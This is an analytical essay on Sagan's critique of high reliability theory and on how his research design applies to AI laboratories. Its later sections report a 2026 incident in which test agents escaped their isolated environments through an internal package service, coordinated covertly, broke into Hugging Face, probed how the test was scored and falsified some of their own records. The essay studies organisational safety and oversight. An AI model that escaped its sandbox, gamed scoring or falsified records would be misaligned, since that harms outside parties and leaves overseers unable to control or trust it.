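The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a symposium on Sagan's book in 1994. According to Mascini's *Risky Information* (1998), much of it concerned whether Sagan had stated high reliability theory correctly. La Porte titled his contribution "A Strawman Speaks Up". Bourrier reports that he denied the theories were competitors and said the Berkeley research could be seen as a continuation of Perrow's. Perrow did not accept this attempt to reconcile the theories. La Porte and Rochlin wrote a rejoinder to Perrow, and Sagan replied with "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability", which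 continued the book's emphasis on power and interests inside organisations.

La Porte's complaint seems partly justified. Bourrier says that the Berkeley group never meant to take a large sample and check which organisations qualified as high reliability organisations, and that it never counted NASA as one. A description of a few successful organisations doesn't imply that any organisation with the same features will succeed. If the theory was only such a description, Sagan tested a prediction that its founders had not made.

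But this defence makes the theory much less useful. If the theory only describes organisations that have succeeded, the managers of a nuclear arsenal, or of anything else, can't conclude from it that copying those organisations will make them safe. The Berkeley researchers might accept that, since they avoided giving recommendations. But many people who later adopted their ideas did want recommendations, and Sagan's criticism applies to them even if it doesn't apply to La Porte.

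The two camps also disagreed about evidence. Perrow suspected that the Berkeley researchers had grown too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively. He and Sagan relied mainly on documents, many of them written after something had gone wrong. Bourrier groups the sociologist Lee Clarke with them. Clarke's 1993 review of Sagan's book was titled "Drs. Pangloss and Strangelove Meet Organizational Theory", which compares the optimists to Voltaire's foolish philosopher. Researchers who watch a crew at work see small errors and quick corrections that nobody writes down, while those who read accident files mostly see errors that weren't caught as early.

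Leveson and colleagues blame the deadlock on both theories because the theories' central terms are too vague to settle the argument. They ask whether a plane crash proves the pessimists right or a falling crash rate proves the optimists right. They also argue that the absence of any accidental nuclear detonation in over 60 years counts against Perrow. Perrow did not say that such accidents should be frequent, though the record is a fair challenge to anyone who does. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, found that the core arguments had hardly changed since and the issues remained unresolved.

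### The missing count

None of these arguments can establish how dangerous the arsenal was without a count of the operations that went well. Roberts, of the Berkeley group, proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that almost any hazardous organisation passes this test, since one can imagine a failure at every second of the day. Sagan's near-accidents would even count in the military's favour under Roberts's definition. Dulac and colleagues recommend using accident rates for a particular activity over a common period instead.

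Around the time of the missile crisis, B-52s on airborne alert flew some 20 million miles without a reported accident. This partial record is impressive and should be considered alongside the klaxon incident at Volk Field. But by a standard statistical rule, it is still compatible with a true rate of about one accident every 7 million miles, which would be alarming over years of flying. For false warnings, it would be useful to know how often a planned check caught an error early, compared with how often it failed and something else intervened.

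Reports of near-accidents are also an unreliable basis for a count. Mascini studied 208 reports of accidents and near-accidents by employees of an industrial company. The employees judged colleagues more harshly when they worked with them less closely and when the event had left no visible damage. These two factors and the difference in rank explained about 41% of the variation in harshness. In *The limits to safety*, Pidgeon (1997) argues that blame is a political problem that needs political solutions, and cites aviation reporting schemes as examples. If Air Force units behaved like the employees Mascini studied, Sagan's files probably omit some near-accidents and misdescribe the causes of others.

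### Sagan's own judgement

Sagan says that the country had asked the military to do the impossible, and he does not conclude that the military was careless. It had to be always able to launch a devastating attack at a moment's notice, and never have a serious accident or an unauthorised launch. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never dilemma". In the passage that Milan reproduces, Sagan says that the military did better than anyone should have expected, but with "less success than we knew".

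High reliability theory requires safety to be the organisation's first priority, and the dilemma makes that harder to claim. Measures that keep weapons ready to fire can make an accident more likely, and the military also had other goals. Borrie describes how the Air Force resisted adding safety devices to warheads in the 1970s because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons.

Sagan attributes the problems he found to "the inherent limits of organizational safety". The episodes support a weaker claim, because better wiring would have prevented the alarm at Volk Field and an unarmed aircraft would have removed the danger at Thule. He is more convincing when he argues that people who expect nuclear weapons to stay safe indefinitely should have to show why, and should not appeal to "a perfect safety record that never really existed."

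## Applying the test to AI laboratories

Most writers on AI have gone to the research on accidents for advice. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) argued that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must work as a high reliability organisation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) looked to Perrow and the Berkeley group for lessons, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) tried to reconcile the two theories. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) urged developers to go beyond high-reliability practice. *Machine Failing* (2024) discussed the debate between the theories as it applies to military software. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applied high-reliability principles to AI agents rather than to the companies that build them.

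Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) come closer to Sagan's subject in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, where they ask whether AI laboratories are drifting towards disaster. They cite his book for its account of how political pressure and bureaucratic interests affect the units of an organisation, but they don't discuss his choice of a most-likely case. No published work on AI laboratories appears to use that design, so the two arguments below, which apply it to AI, have no known precedent.

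### Studying organisations that failed

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls it the "normalization of deviance" when people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and the breach comes to seem normal. Barkett and colleagues trace this process through the Challenger launch, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them unusually well.

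Tracing past decisions step by step is a sensible way to learn how drift works. At Boeing, for example, engineers gradually gave a piece of flight-control software more power over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. Researchers can follow those steps only because investigators later reconstructed them.

But studying disasters can't show how often drift ends in one. Suppose 1,000 organisations work under heavy pressure to deliver. Whether 10 of them or 500 have a disaster, a researcher who studies three of the disasters will find heavy pressure in all three. Barkett and colleagues accept this and say their cases establish "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure."

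Sagan's study can't be used to estimate a rate either, since it covers one organisation. But he chose that organisation for its favourable conditions, and it had not suffered its worst outcome, so he could have found that its safeguards worked. A study of Challenger could not have found this, because it starts from a known failure.

Barkett and colleagues also admit that the full record of drift exists only after the failure that drift predicts. Safety researchers have resigned from AI laboratories, and laboratories have rewritten their safety policies, but both facts also fit an organisation that is learning under difficult conditions. This may slightly overstate the problem, because Sagan assembled a detailed record of an organisation that had avoided catastrophe, although he did so decades later and from formerly secret files.

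One proposed test doesn't need a disaster. Researchers would code successive versions of each laboratory's safety policy and compare the changes with outside events. If the laboratory is learning, changes should follow new information about safety, and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities should become stricter or more precise. If it is drifting, changes should follow competitors' moves, and the language should become more permissive. An advantage of the test is that researchers fix the predictions before looking at the data. Its weakness is that it measures written policy, and a laboratory could keep strict wording while its staff stopped following it. A safety discovery and a rival's release may also come in the same month, making it hard to tell which one prompted a change.

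### From the arsenal to the laboratory

The first argument for applying Sagan's findings to AI is that if the US military fell short of high reliability despite its money, discipline and fear of disaster, commercial laboratories with less of each should fall short too. This argument holds only if laboratories face hazards comparable to the military's and are less able to handle them.

The hazards of AI and nuclear weapons are only partly comparable. AI systems are interactively complex, but a laboratory can usually postpone a test or a training run without harm, while officers assessing a missile warning had minutes to respond. Coupling is tighter once agents act at machine speed or customers depend on a model. Unlike warheads, AI systems may also try to deceive the people testing them, a hazard that high-reliability engineers have rarely faced. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment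 Research* (Navaie, 2026) points out that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so a pass can be misleading.

Two papers give some support to ranking laboratories below the military. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts the "move fast and break things" habits of software companies with the methodical testing that accident prevention requires. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a constant rush in AI development that reduces safety margins. But Sagan found that military discipline could frighten people into hiding mistakes, so having less of it is not clearly a disadvantage. Barkett and colleagues concede that people in AI safety are much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They doubt that awareness is enough, but say this is hard to verify.

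*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that many uses of the analogy do not need the two technologies to be closely alike. Nuclear history can provide concepts, serve as a warning about policies that are unlikely to work, or make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But the argument from Sagan does need a close likeness, because it applies a prediction about nuclear weapons to AI laboratories. Hatz also reports the worry that nuclear history is a single case, with no record of what would have happened otherwise.

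The nuclear case shows that ample money, backups and sincere concern were not enough to ensure safety in at least one organisation, so an AI laboratory seems to need more than these to show that it is safe. Sagan's evidence does little to establish how likely a laboratory is to fail.

### Picking the best-placed laboratory

The second argument applies Sagan's research design directly to AI laboratories, without comparing them to nuclear weapons. A researcher would identify the laboratory with the best conditions for safety and look for serious failures there. If the researcher found many, laboratories with worse conditions and similar technology would probably have them too.

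The ranking is difficult. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, and eight scored 10% or lower on risk culture. xAI received one of the higher scores, 50%, partly because it said it might survey employees for their views on future developments. These scores measure what companies wrote, which is a poor guide to whether an engineer who reports a problem gets an answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders assess companies' actual safety and security practices, which would be a much better basis for a ranking.

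Published research does not yet help much in applying the test. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited independent verification of its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such verification could be as high as 28%.

The best laboratory is also not necessarily a most-likely case for high reliability theory. If every laboratory lacks several of the conditions the theory requires, a failure at the best one is evidence about the other laboratories but hardly counts against the theory, because an optimist could say that nobody had tried the theory's advice.

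The researcher would also have to define failure in advance. Failure might mean that an AI agent reached a system outside its test environment without permission, and no planned safeguard stopped it within 24 hours. Any such definition is somewhat arbitrary, but without one a critic can count every odd behaviour as a near-accident, and the company can count every recovery as a success.

### The Hugging Face incident

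In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test measured how well models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. But the agents could install software from an internal package service, and they found ways to use it to leave one another messages and reach the internet.

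METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

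OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. The table follows the account in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | An agent using the message board, and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | Agents went on using both |
| **27 June** | Agents scanning the internal network and using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
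| **5 July** | Agents had taken control of the package service, which had crashed | Staff rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| **19 July** | Unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI's network | Staff stopped the tests and connected them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

The leaders who handled the 5 July outage did not know about the message board or its significance, although on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. Much the same happened at Three Mile Island, where operators repeated a known mistake while Babcock and Wilcox memos about it were still circulating.

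OpenAI had some features of a most-likely case. It had money, expert staff, an internal safety advisory group and a board committee on safety, and it already monitored the written reasoning of many models used inside the company. But this monitoring did not cover these tests. After the incident, OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. Such rules would be basic requirements under high reliability theory, so OpenAI probably did not qualify as a most-likely case.

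Optimists could abuse this reply, since someone can find a missing condition after any accident. But here an auditor could have recorded the gap in monitoring in June, before the break-in, so the incident is weak evidence against the theory. Suppose such an incident, in an organisation with these gaps, has a probability of 0.7 under high reliability theory and 0.8 under normal accidents theory. Someone who began with 50% confidence in each theory would still have about 47% confidence in high reliability theory.

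Neither camp had published a forecast for OpenAI, but their general predictions are clear enough to compare with what happened. Optimists expect staff to pass on weak signals and the organisation to learn from them, which mostly did not happen for more than seven weeks. Pessimists expect trouble to come through shared components and the safeguards themselves, and the package service fits this closely. OpenAI had set it up partly to keep agents from contacting the public internet directly, but it became their main way out. The test was also a safety measure, meant to show which protections a model would need before release. Sagan's bomber at Thule was similarly a safeguard that created a danger.

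Tight coupling fits the incident less well, because OpenAI's staff had weeks in which they could have stopped the tests without losing much. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it had improved its monitors with hindsight. If that is right, the incident looks more like what Perrow calls a preventable accident than an inevitable one. It is better evidence for Sagan's additions about how information gets stuck inside organisations than for Perrow's claim about complexity and coupling.

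No planned safeguard at OpenAI is known to have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why so many ended then. Hugging Face had begun its own response and replaced some of the stolen credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was affected. The alert on 19 July did help to end a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

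The company's response offers more support for the optimists' view. OpenAI paused some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and extended its monitoring. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This shifts the burden of proof from the person who wants to stop to the person who wants to continue. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive, and the new rule is such an agreement. The rule would be stronger evidence of learning if OpenAI kept it while a competitor was ahead.

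### Access to the evidence

Long after the events, Sagan read files that officials had written for one another, but researchers who study AI laboratories depend on what companies publish and on the terms they offer visitors. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) could report the missed warnings because OpenAI had described them. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) noted the same day that the company had still not disclosed some matters.

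METR had unusually good access for the industry. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI chose the investigation's period, which began on 26 June and so excluded the signs in late May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. It also says that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

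These investigators had better material in one respect than Sagan, who had no transcript of what an officer was thinking during a false alarm. But the agents had researched how to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. There was also too much for people to read, so the team had to rely heavily on AI tools, which it describes as often unreliable.

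The larger problem for anyone following Sagan is that METR studied the agents and not the company. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. A researcher would need to study the organisation to explain why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, but the only account of that decision comes from OpenAI.

Disclosure is also uneven. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A laboratory could more easily keep quiet about a failure that never left its network, and a study like Sagan's would most need to know about those near-accidents. A clean public record is therefore weak evidence of safety. Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous, no-fault reporting like the aviation scheme that Perrow praised, and investigators modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board,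 which publishes its findings in full. A reader commenting on the LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* made a similar demand and suggested that the law should require laboratories to give investigators access after sufficiently severe incidents.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. To answer Sagan's questions, investigators would also need the messages staff exchanged in late May, the on-call notes from 27 June, and interviews with people who could speak without risking their jobs.
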